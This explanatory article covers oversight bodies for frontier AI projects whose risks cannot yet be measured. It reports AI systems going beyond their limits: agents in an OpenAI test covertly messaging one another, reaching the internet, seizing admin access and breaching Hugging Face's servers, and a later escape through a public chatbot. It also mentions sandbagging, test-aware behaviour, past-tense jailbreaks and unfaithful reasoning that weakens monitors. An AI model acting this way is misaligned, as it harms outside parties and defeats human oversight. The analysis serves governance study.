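# Oversight bodies for AI projects whose risks cannot yet be measured

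## What an oversight body is, and what it means for a risk to be unmeasured

An oversight body is a group outside a project team that reviews the team's decisions and can advise on them, delay them or refuse them. In artificial intelligence (AI), these decisions are mostly about whether to train, test or release a model, and the bodies range from committees of company staff to government agencies. Medicine has had similar bodies for decades in the ethics boards that approve experiments on patients. AI adds the difficulty that a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, may carry harms for which nobody can give a defensible estimate of probability or size. These are called unmeasured risks, and a reviewer has to say yes or no without those estimates.

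When a company wants to release a new model, an oversight body decides whether to allow it, or has a say before someone else decides. People often confuse this job with three related ones, none of which includes deciding whether a particular model is released. An evaluator tests the model, for example to see whether it can break into a computer network or will explain how to grow a pathogen. An auditor checks the model or the company against a standard, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised in its own policy. A legislature writes the rules that everyone in the industry must follow.

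In practice the jobs overlap. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) list tasks a company's ethics board could take on besides reviewing releases, such as commissioning an outside audit or itself trying to get round a model's safety filter. They also warn that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they think the board is doing it for them. A board that can only advise is also easy to bypass. In 2022 Axon, the company that makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

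The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, found that at the end of 2025 there was still no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk was acceptable.

### From plan to general release

A frontier model starts as a plan that sets how large a training run to pay for (the computation that produces the model), what data to use, and which abilities to aim for. Building a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a bad plan is hard to abandon once the company has bought the chips and hired the staff. Data choices also have lasting effects. Researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge useful for biological attacks. If a company leaves the filter out of its plan, it gives up that protection before there is a model to test.

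In the next stage, pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. The model sometimes develops abilities that nobody predicted, so the company may not fully know what its own model can do.

Reinforcement learning then shapes the base model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. The reward can favour outputs that the developers did not intend. Researchers have trained models that give false information to complete a task, and the behaviour persisted despite safety measures.

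Testing is the obvious stage at which to catch this, though it isn't clearly separate from training, because developers usually alternate between the two until the results satisfy them. Tests can miss a great deal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that evaluators may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or worse tools than its later users will have. Some models can tell a test from real use. Others have performed below their ability in experiments, which researchers call sandbagging. A few tests are themselves hazardous, since checking for weapons skills can mean asking the model to perform the dangerous task.

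The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff use a model that has not been released to the public and may never be. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first. According to Ziosi and colleagues, outsiders know much less about how companies decide to deploy a model internally than about how they decide to release one. A mistake at this stage can affect the company's own code and security systems before anyone outside has heard of the model.

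In a limited release, selected customers use the model, usually through an online service that the company controls. They have their own purposes, some of them malicious, and find uses that no tester tried. The company can still monitor the traffic, close accounts and withdraw the model.

General release multiplies all of this because other firms build the model into their products, so one flaw can surface in a hospital and a bank in the same week. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can withdraw them.

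The order is not strict. Developers keep adjusting models after release and may further train one that millions of people already use, so there is no obvious time to convene a committee.

### Risk and uncertainty

The standard vocabulary for hazards that can't be measured comes from the American economist Frank Knight. In ordinary speech, "risk" covers both measurable and unmeasurable hazards. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) kept the word for the measurable kind and called the other kind "uncertainty". He used the distinction to explain why businesses earn profits at all, arguing that competition can deal with measurable hazards but that unmeasurable ones leave room for gain and loss.

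Whether a risk can be measured depends on whether there is a group of similar cases. Anyone can work out the chances for a die from its shape. Nobody can do that for a building fire, but an insurer can estimate the chance from its records. Suppose that one building in 1,000 burns each year and that the insurer covers 10,000 of them. For *n* independent buildings, each with probability *p* of burning, the expected number of fires is *np* and the standard deviation is √(*np*(1−*p*)). That gives about 10 fires, give or take 3. With a million buildings, it gives 1,000 fires, give or take 32. The margin falls from roughly a third of the total to about 3%, so the insurer can treat fires as an ordinary cost of doing business.

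*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* illustrates uncertainty with a manufacturer who is considering enlarging a factory. The manufacturer can estimate the outcome, and even how good that estimate is. But the decision is so particular that there aren't enough similar ones to form a record against which to check the estimate.

Knight did not think the line was sharp. Cases are never wholly alike or wholly unique, so they vary by degree between the insurer's and the manufacturer's. He also conceded that a person facing a single decision will estimate a rough probability and act on it, whether or not the risk can be measured. Someone could go further and argue that unmeasured risk is not a real problem, because a committee can average its members' probabilities and act on the result.

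That works fairly well for one person placing a bet, but less well for an oversight body, which may have to settle a dispute between a developer who puts the chance of disaster at one in a million and a reviewer who puts it at one in a hundred. Without comparable past cases, neither can show that the other is wrong. A defensible probability, here, is one that would hold up in such a dispute.

Aviation risk can be measured because there are a great many flights to count. Ziosi and colleagues note that in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the individual company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. But there is no relevant history for loss of control, in which AI systems would operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit still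 call for risk assessments, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, finds that they largely leave the method undefined.

Even if an AI developer knew how often its models failed, it could not calculate risk the way a fire insurer does. The insurer assumes that fires happen independently. AI failures can happen at the same time, because a very large number of products rely on a small number of models, and separately developed models may share weaknesses.

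### Three ways for an AI risk to be unmeasured

Knight's distinction is mostly about likelihood. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) points out that with frontier models, it is also uncertain what the effects will be and who will feel them. So it helps to specify what is unknown.

Sometimes the harm is familiar and only its rate is unknown. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who never consented to them. Many cases are on record, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Public incident databases don't fill this gap, because they depend largely on voluntary reports and may over-represent cases that drew attention. Calculating a rate also requires figures on how many people use the models and for what, which companies only partly disclose. This is still the most tractable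 kind of ignorance, because the missing data could be collected.

In other cases a test exists but may not predict what happens in real use. When researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so a reviewer who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem.

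Tests of what a model can do also have a more basic limit, which is that they cover at most part of the risk. A crude estimate of expected harm from deliberate misuse would multiply the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help, and the damage from each success. At best, a test helps estimate the chance of success, and it gives no information about how many people will try.

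The hardest case is a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts frontier AI with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug damages the liver knows what liver damage is and roughly what it costs, and needs to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, the relevant event may be one that nobody has identified. The paper sorts catastrophes into those that have already happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined.

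Once somebody has imagined an event and written it down as a scenario, an underwriter can put a price on it. For example, a US government programme on terrorism insurance asks insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with a specified quantity of radioactive caesium and wind direction.

No one can give an example of an unimagined harm from AI, because naming a harm requires imagining it. The nearest documented case is a familiar harm reached by an unexpected route. Developers had trained models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers then found that rephrasing a request, for instance in the past tense, could get round the refusal. A wholly new type of harm would be worse, and more of the usual testing might not reveal it. Knight also allowed for this, writing that some events are "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they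 hardly count as errors of judgement.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting to act on a risk until it can be measured can make the technology harder to change. David Collingridge, a researcher in science and technology studies, explained why in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, changing it has become slow and expensive. His best-known line begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism*, 2018).

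Changing a technology late is hard for political reasons as much as technical ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and some of them acquire an interest in keeping it. The planning team on an AI project can change almost anything in a meeting, but it has no model to examine. After general release, the team has plenty of evidence from real users, and thousands of businesses would object to losing the product.

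The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a closely related problem, the "evidence dilemma", and adds that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work.

AI comes as a series of models, and each release provides some evidence about the next, which partly softens the dilemma. But this evidence helps least when a new model has an ability that its predecessors lacked, which is when a reviewer would most want it.

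Collingridge did not think control was hopeless. He wanted people to choose technologies and decisions they could correct later, keep several options open, and prefer designs that tolerate mistakes. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma and neglect much of the rest of his work. A system of many small units leaves more room for the approach he recommended than a few very large ones, but frontier AI is built around a handful of enormous models.

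He also thought that knowing about a whole class of similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes, even when they didn't know the particular technology. Knight had the related idea of grouping one person's judgements across many situations to see how steady they are. An oversight body could build such a record by writing down its forecasts and checking them afterwards, though this would take years and provide little information about the rarest disasters.

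### Kinds of oversight body

Existing bodies differ in how close they are to the project and in what they can force it to do. Microsoft's AI and ethics committee, AETHER, was advisory when Schuett and colleagues described it in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, publishes technical guidance for its field. The European Commission's legal powers to enforce the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the expert survey of the same name.

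| Kind of body | Example | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| Company committee | Microsoft's AETHER committee (as of 2023) | Advise senior leaders |
| Board committee | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halt the release of a model |
| Outside trust | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choose a majority of the company's directors |
| Industry body | Frontier Model Forum | Publish guidance, with no power over a member's release |
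| Government agency | European Commission, under the EU AI Act | Restrict a model's access to the EU market or order its recall |

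## Which decisions come to review, and at what stage

Engineers at a frontier AI company make far more decisions every day than any committee could review, such as starting training runs, changing reward settings and launching tests. An oversight body therefore needs a trigger, a rule that sends some decisions to it and leaves the rest with the project team. Most triggers depend on how much computing power a model took to train, or on what the model can do. A less common idea is to send a decision for review because nobody understands it well enough.

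### Computing power

A developer can estimate the size of a training run before it starts. The usual approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

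For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, that gives:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which gives the developer extra duties to test the model and report on it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. This model's training compute is six times the European threshold and 40% below the Californian one. With the same number of parameters, the developer could train on about 33 trillion tokens before reaching California's threshold.

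Before a training run starts, a developer and a reviewer can agree on how many operations it will take, even if they can't agree on the chance of disaster. But the number of operations is only a proxy for what the model can do, and the relationship between the two keeps changing.

If better training methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, matching the example model would take 3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year, 1.5 × 10²⁵ after two, and 0.75 × 10²⁵ after three, which is below the European threshold. The first company to build a model with some dangerous ability would therefore have to report it, but a company that matched it three years later would not. Cheaper chips also let more firms cross the threshold with models that nobody is worried about. Lowering the threshold would cover dangerous models trained with less computation, but also a great many harmless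 ones. The European Commission can change the EU threshold, but it would have to do so repeatedly.

The formula also fits pretraining better than the stages after it. In reinforcement learning, a model may make many long attempts at each task, and a company can spend more computation when it runs the finished model. Two models of the same size can behave very differently.

### Capability thresholds

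A capability threshold is closer to what worries a reviewer. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model needs extra protection. Under this policy, it tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. In each area, the company works out how a model could lead to severe harm and sets the level of ability at which that becomes a real possibility. It promises not to deploy a model above that level until it has built adequate safeguards. The "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

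Relying on thresholds is circular because a company can't find out whether a model has crossed one until it has built and tested the model. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. That was worth knowing before the release. But if the danger is that someone steals the model, or that it does damage during testing, the finding comes after the danger has begun.

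A threshold also needs safeguards that take effect when a model reaches it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a watchdog campaign by staff of two advocacy groups, points out that the framework listed no safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had planned to update the document before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. The company then announced protections such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption. The campaign objects that OpenAI was improvising these protections when it should have had them ready.

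Testing unfinished versions of a model partly avoids the circularity. In an early version of its framework, quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised an evaluation at every doubling of "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better training methods. Without that adjustment, a company that started testing at 10²⁴ operations would test the example model six times before reaching 6 × 10²⁵. The last test would come at 3.2 × 10²⁵, with nearly half of the training still to go.

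Another approach is to start with cheap tests and run expensive ones only if the model does well on those. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from a nonprofit that evaluates models, has a threshold for general ability, then "pre-hazard" thresholds, then thresholds for the hazardous abilities.

Both methods depend on abilities growing gradually, so that a weak result today means there is time before a strong one. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* raises a similar concern that learning from one deployment to the next may fail in the most dangerous situations, where something changes abruptly.

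### Uncertainty as a trigger

A compute or capability trigger needs a numerical threshold, which is hard to set for a harm that nobody has foreseen. Medical ethics boards in the United States instead mostly review "research", which federal rules define as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. This definition may cover a fairly harmless study but not a hospital trying out a diagnostic model to improve its own service. *Governing AI-Driven Health Research* (Friesen et al., 2021) proposes that ethics boards choose cases by how risky and uncertain they are, whether or not they count as research.

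The proposal was about health, but labels can have the same effect at AI companies. A team can call a project a prototype, an internal experiment or a routine evaluation, all of which sound as if they don't need committee review.

An uncertainty trigger has two problems. If the project team decides whether it is uncertain, the most overconfident teams will get the least review. If the oversight body decides, it could reasonably say that everything at the frontier is uncertain and end up reviewing every decision.

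A workable rule for sending projects to review would probably rely on facts that an outsider can check without estimating a probability: whether the company has trained a model in this way before, whether it has switched off the usual safeguards, whether the system could reach computers that belong to somebody else, and whether the system has done something the staff can't explain. The last is particularly useful because it can send a project to review halfway through, when a compute estimate made at the start would not help. The company would have to accept that some reviews would be a waste of time.

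### What a review can achieve at each stage

The trigger largely determines when the review happens, because a body can apply a compute trigger to a plan but can apply a capability threshold only to a system that already exists.

| Point of review | What the reviewer knows | What a refusal can still prevent | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The planned size, data and aims, and how earlier models turned out | Everything, including theft of the model and accidents in testing | Idle chips and staff, but little spending on the run itself |
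| During training | Test results for unfinished versions, and logs of what the model did on its tasks | Bad habits that would grow with more training, and later harms | An interrupted run on expensive chips |
| Before internal deployment | Tests of the finished model | Damage to the company's own systems, and the model's influence on its successors | Staff go without a tool that rivals may have |
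| Before release | All of the above, plus the experience of staff who have used the model | Misuse by customers, and copying or failures on a large scale | Lost sales, and users who wait for the benefits |

As a project advances, reviewers learn more about its risks but can prevent less of the harm, which is an instance of Collingridge's dilemma. A body that meets before training has so little evidence that it may approve everything or refuse on instinct. It would do better to set conditions, such as when the company must stop and test.

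There is a good case for review during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what the company later found in the records of one training run. As the run went on, the model became more likely to probe parts of the computer system it wasn't supposed to touch and to send messages it wasn't supposed to send. A committee could not have known this before training began, and would have learned it too late if it had waited until just before release to meet.

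Delay before release is the most visible kind of delay, and its drawbacks are the best known. A model that is good at finding security flaws can also help people fix them, so holding it back withholds that help. Delaying a release also doesn't stop the company from using the model itself. If it does so for months, its staff benefit from the model while the public is exposed to some of the risk.

Even so, much of the existing oversight focuses on release. The strongest power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is to halt a release, and the 30-day window for US government review also comes before release. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework largely covers models that the company deploys externally, while the older Preparedness Framework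 also covers internal ones. The difference matters because SB 53 penalizes breaches of the newer policy.

### A board for internal deployment

Stix and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They work with Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They were particularly worried about models that help build other models, because one with the wrong goals could affect its successors before anyone outside the developer knew it existed. They also worried that a company could gain a great deal of power from systems nobody else had seen.

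One proposal would extend safety frameworks to internal use and create an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. Before staff used a new model, the company would test it and decide who could use it and for what. The board would oversee those decisions so that the people who most want to use the model would not be the only ones judging whether it is ready.

The most obvious objection to reviewing systems that only a few employees use is that it slows down research. A company could argue to its board that a ten-person experiment is less risky than a product with a hundred million users. That is true of misuse, since ten employees are less likely to include a criminal, but the model itself isn't necessarily less dangerous, because researchers often give it more computing power and fewer restrictions than customers would get.

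Deciding when internal deployment begins is harder. If it begins when employees start using the model for their work, the board would miss training and testing, which come earlier. It would be safer for the board to begin its review as soon as the model can act on a computer system, whatever the company calls the work, since OpenAI had an accident at that point in 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

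In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task by using software tools. OpenAI ran its agents in "sandboxes", closed environments that it had tried to cut off from the internet. The company has published a detailed chronology, which shows several points at which somebody could have stopped the test.

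The first security incident began on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared store of software. Over the following days, more agents began to use the store as a message board, and by May 26 some had accessed the internet, which was forbidden. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access at about that time. But the leaders who handled the next security incident, in July, did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered.

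On June 27, a monitoring tool sent an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using the shared store to pass messages and move around the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required".

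This is probably the most instructive of these decisions, because the staff had correctly identified where the activity came from. That may have reassured them, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack things, and an alert about hacking looks like a sign that the test is working.

Late on July 4, the agents' activity crashed the shared store. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw on July 6, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

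By July 8, agents were on the internet again. Between July 10 and July 13, they got into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents communicated with each other, and around 700 of them took part in the attack.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until July 20, after a new alert the day before. It stopped the active ExploitGym tests, told Hugging Face, and disclosed its involvement publicly on July 21. It stopped all training and use of the main research model on July 25. Four days later, it found and shut down another version from the same family.

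The harm happened during testing, before any decision about release. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so a body that only reviewed releases would never have heard of it. OpenAI's customers were unaffected, and the company that was harmed had no say in whether the tests went ahead. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC had any part in these decisions.

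A compute threshold would not have singled out the research model, which was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI had trained the research model to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. A capability threshold would not have helped much either, since the agents escaped during a test meant to measure their capabilities. An uncertainty trigger would have done better, because the company was training for new behaviour and had switched off safeguards for the test, and by late May a team had seen agents doing things nobody had authorised.

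The June 27 alert was a good reason to pause the run for a few days, though that is easier to see in hindsight. Models often behave oddly in training, and most of the time nothing serious follows, so a committee that stopped a run every time would stop many harmless ones. But this alert was much more serious than the usual odd behavior, and a short pause would have done very little harm compared with what followed.

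A reviewer could also have asked before the test began what an agent would do if it couldn't finish a task. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. There had already been a hint of the answer on May 8, when an agent given an accidentally impossible spreadsheet task kept trying to complete it and tried to break into the software store.

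OpenAI also had a monitoring system that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a bit generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it knew what to look for, but the company already had the basic tool in May.

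Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems, after staff accidentally left them in environments that weren't closed off. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

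### OpenAI's pause and restart

In late July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It announced the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. After the two weeks, the company resumed smaller training runs and tests but kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

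Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any AI development over safety. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of some parts of training. Outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the hack at between $4 million and $15 million, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions a leading system costs.

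OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. For the most severe alerts, staff are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that it is a false alarm. This rule would have required a reason to continue the June 27 test, which carried on because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

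It also made monitoring compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Using an existing model as the yardstick is a neat way to set a capability threshold. Staff still have to judge how capable the new model is, but they can turn monitoring on before they settle that question.

On August 26, OpenAI said the largest run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended. According to Not For Private Gain, the company restarted the run on August 28. The two-day gap isn't suspicious in itself, since the work had been going on for weeks. OpenAI deserves some credit for imposing an expensive delay on itself, but it also decided when to pause, what evidence would justify a restart and whether it had that evidence. A restart needs review at least as much as a new run does, because by then the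 company has been paying for the delay and badly wants it to end.

Another escape occurred on September 20, about a month after OpenAI announced the new controls. An agent working on an information-search task, supposedly without internet access, found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. If this counted as a severe alert, the model ran about two hours longer than the August rule allowed.

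OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models and said it would not resume until it had confirmed the fix and made further attempts to break the system. Kahn concludes that the August improvements were not enough, which is hard to dispute. The company did notice this escape in minutes, whereas in the spring it had taken weeks to understand what its agents were doing, so it had become much better at detecting escapes even though it was still poor at stopping them.

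On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would put a review in the middle of training, where the trouble had started in May. OpenAI described the guidelines as early and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

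### The November proposal for shared thresholds

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had been calling since August for ways to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries. On November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman set out a plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

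*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal for AI companies to agree on limits to how far the most capable systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable.

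To measure progress towards a threshold, OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at each of *n* positions, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If it improved to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4, so lower scores are better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

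Perplexity's advantage as a trigger is that a developer can calculate it from a base model that only predicts text, without giving the model tools or asking it to attack anything. That avoids some of the circularity of capability tests. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity also reflects better training methods. But companies could compare scores only if they used the same text and none of the models had seen it in training.

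The larger weakness of perplexity is that it measures prediction, while the Hugging Face incident was a problem of behaviour. OpenAI's own technical report says that much of a model's behaviour takes shape in training after pretraining. Two developers could start from base models with the same perplexity and reward them for different things, and one might produce a much more reckless agent. A low perplexity score would be a reason to look harder at a model, but a reviewer couldn't decide from it whether to let the project continue.

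Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies were following the rules, or what would happen to a company that broke them. It is also unclear what counts as being able to monitor a model. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning, but Forlini points out that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is doing. A company could show a reviewer thousands of pages of sensible-looking reasoning without showing that it can monitor the model. Somebody would have to decide whether this evidence was good enough, and if the company itself decided, the arrangement would be much the same as the one under which the tests restarted on July 7.

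## Who sits on the body and who appoints them

An oversight body needs members who can understand a developer's evidence and are free to reject it. Such people are hard to find for frontier models, because a good way to learn how the models work is to help build one. Medicine has long had a milder version of this problem. In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) approve research on human subjects, and most of their members are colleagues of the researchers whose work they judge.

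### The rule for medical review boards

The US rule on who sits on an institutional review board (IRB), 45 CFR 46.107, requires at least five members with varying backgrounds (Code of Federal Regulations, *IRB membership*, 2020). At least one must have mainly scientific concerns, at least one must have mainly non-scientific concerns, and at least one must have no other connection with the institution and no immediate family there. The same person can be both the non-scientist and the outsider, so four of a hospital's own scientists and one local minister would meet these numerical requirements.

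Requiring five members from several fields makes it less likely that one forceful doctor will settle everything, and more likely that somebody knows the law or the community the subjects come from. Without a scientist, the board couldn't tell whether an experiment was designed well enough to justify its risks. The outsider is a check on the institution's interest in its own grants and reputation, and the condition about relatives prevents the institution from giving that seat to a family member of someone who works there.

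Federal agencies have disagreed about who counts as a non-scientist on a review board. The Food and Drug Administration excluded nurses, pharmacists and anyone trained in both a scientific and a non-scientific profession, such as a lawyer who is also a nurse. The health department's research protection office applied a looser test, based on whether someone's background would incline them to see research as an outsider. In 2011 SACHRP, a committee that advises the health secretary, tried to reconcile the two positions. Its *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist* describes the purpose of the role as having someone who does not identify with the researchers under review. A schoolteacher who trained in psychology long ago could therefore count as a non-scientist, while a patent lawyer who specialises in biomedicine could count as a scientist. A board has no quorum without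 a non-scientist, so it can't avoid the requirement by meeting when that member is away.

SACHRP's test would suit an AI body better than a list of professions. A lawyer with no scientific training who has advised AI developers for ten years may still see a proposed release much as the developers do.

The federal rule also bars a member with a conflicting interest in a project from taking part in its review, except to give information the board asks for. The board may invite outside specialists to help, but they can't vote.

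### One outsider among scientists

Requiring at least one outsider is weak protection. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies from around the world. In these studies, non-scientists and outsiders mostly concentrated on the consent form and relied on the scientists for the rest. Several studies found that doctors and scientists dominated the discussion. Non-scientists on review boards tended to think they lacked expertise, whereas members of community advisory boards considered themselves experts on their own communities. An institution may get more out of its outsiders if it tells them what they are there to contribute.

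*Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* (2023) reports that the 28 non-scientists on the boards of the National Institutes of Health said they contributed actively and that others listened to them. But in studies at academic health centres, lay members in similar roles said they felt ill prepared and not respected. These are members' own accounts of their influence, which may differ from how much they changed the decisions.

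The outsider may also be less of an outsider than the rule suggests. *Community Member's Perspective* (Butcher, 2020) describes how Butcher joined the review board at Ochsner, a Louisiana health system, as a representative of the public. Butcher had been a research scientist for more than 50 years, had served on review boards for 25 of them, and had worked at Ochsner after Hurricane Katrina. Butcher volunteered after talking with the head of the board, who was also Butcher's physician. Butcher saw the scientific background as an advantage, and it probably was, but a board that fills its public seat this way mostly gains another scientist.

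*Health Research Ethics Committees in South Africa 12 years into democracy* (2007) suggests reserving a quarter of the seats for lay people and another quarter for community representatives, partly so that the scientists don't intimidate them. *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories* (2021) raises the same concern about American committees on animal research, where one person may be both the only non-scientist and the only member of the public. It also recommends rules about who chooses the community members.

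On an AI body of eight, the South African proportions would give experts four seats. The community seats would be harder to fill than in medicine because a widely used model can affect almost anyone. Citizens' panels are one way to try to fill them. Lay members can still raise points that matter. Tumilty and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than federal regulations do. The participants may have been wrong, but a board made up only of professionals might never have noticed the disagreement.

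### Designs for an AI board

In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, Jordan (2019) took biosafety committees as the closest existing model for such a committee because they review the science with the most uncertainty. These committees oversee genetic engineering experiments in the United States and need at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. Jordan's AI committee would have at least seven human members with expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one unaffiliated member of the community.

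The word "human" is deliberate, because Jordan thought that AI systems might eventually take part. Jordan also wanted one member to speak "for" AI as its abilities grow, much as veterinarians speak for laboratory animals. A seat for the system's interests is hard to justify on a committee that guarantees the public only one. The Hugging Face incident is also a reason to worry about giving a model a say in its own approval.

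The better idea in Jordan's proposal is a second tier, a national committee. A local committee would sort projects into four risk groups, from game software up to systems that could escape human control, and send the riskiest to the national committee. Its members would be less likely to work alongside the people they judge, and the government could recruit them from a wider pool. Jordan warns that earlier review systems suffered from stacked membership and capture by powerful interests, so a national committee would also need protection from both.

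Schuett and colleagues leave more of the design open. They expect most company boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise, and think a diverse board is more likely to identify unprecedented risks. Senior people may find it easier to get information and influence directors, which matters most on a board that can only advise. But they are hard to recruit, and junior people often do the actual work.

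A company's directors can choose the first members themselves, as Axon's did, or set up a separate committee to do it, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Schuett and colleagues prefer to let a board choose its own later members, since otherwise the company could gradually change the board's direction. But members may pick people they already know and agree with. Meta partly counters this by letting the public suggest candidates. Deciding who appoints the people who choose members is also a problem for OpenAI's SSC, a committee of the company's nonprofit board, and for Anthropic's trust.

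Members need to be able to disagree without losing their seats. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never because of how a member decided a case. Members of Meta's board serve three-year terms and can renew them twice. If the company controlled renewal, it could wait for the term of a member it disliked to end, which would make the protection against removal much weaker. A single long term would avoid this problem, but a poorly chosen member would stay longer.

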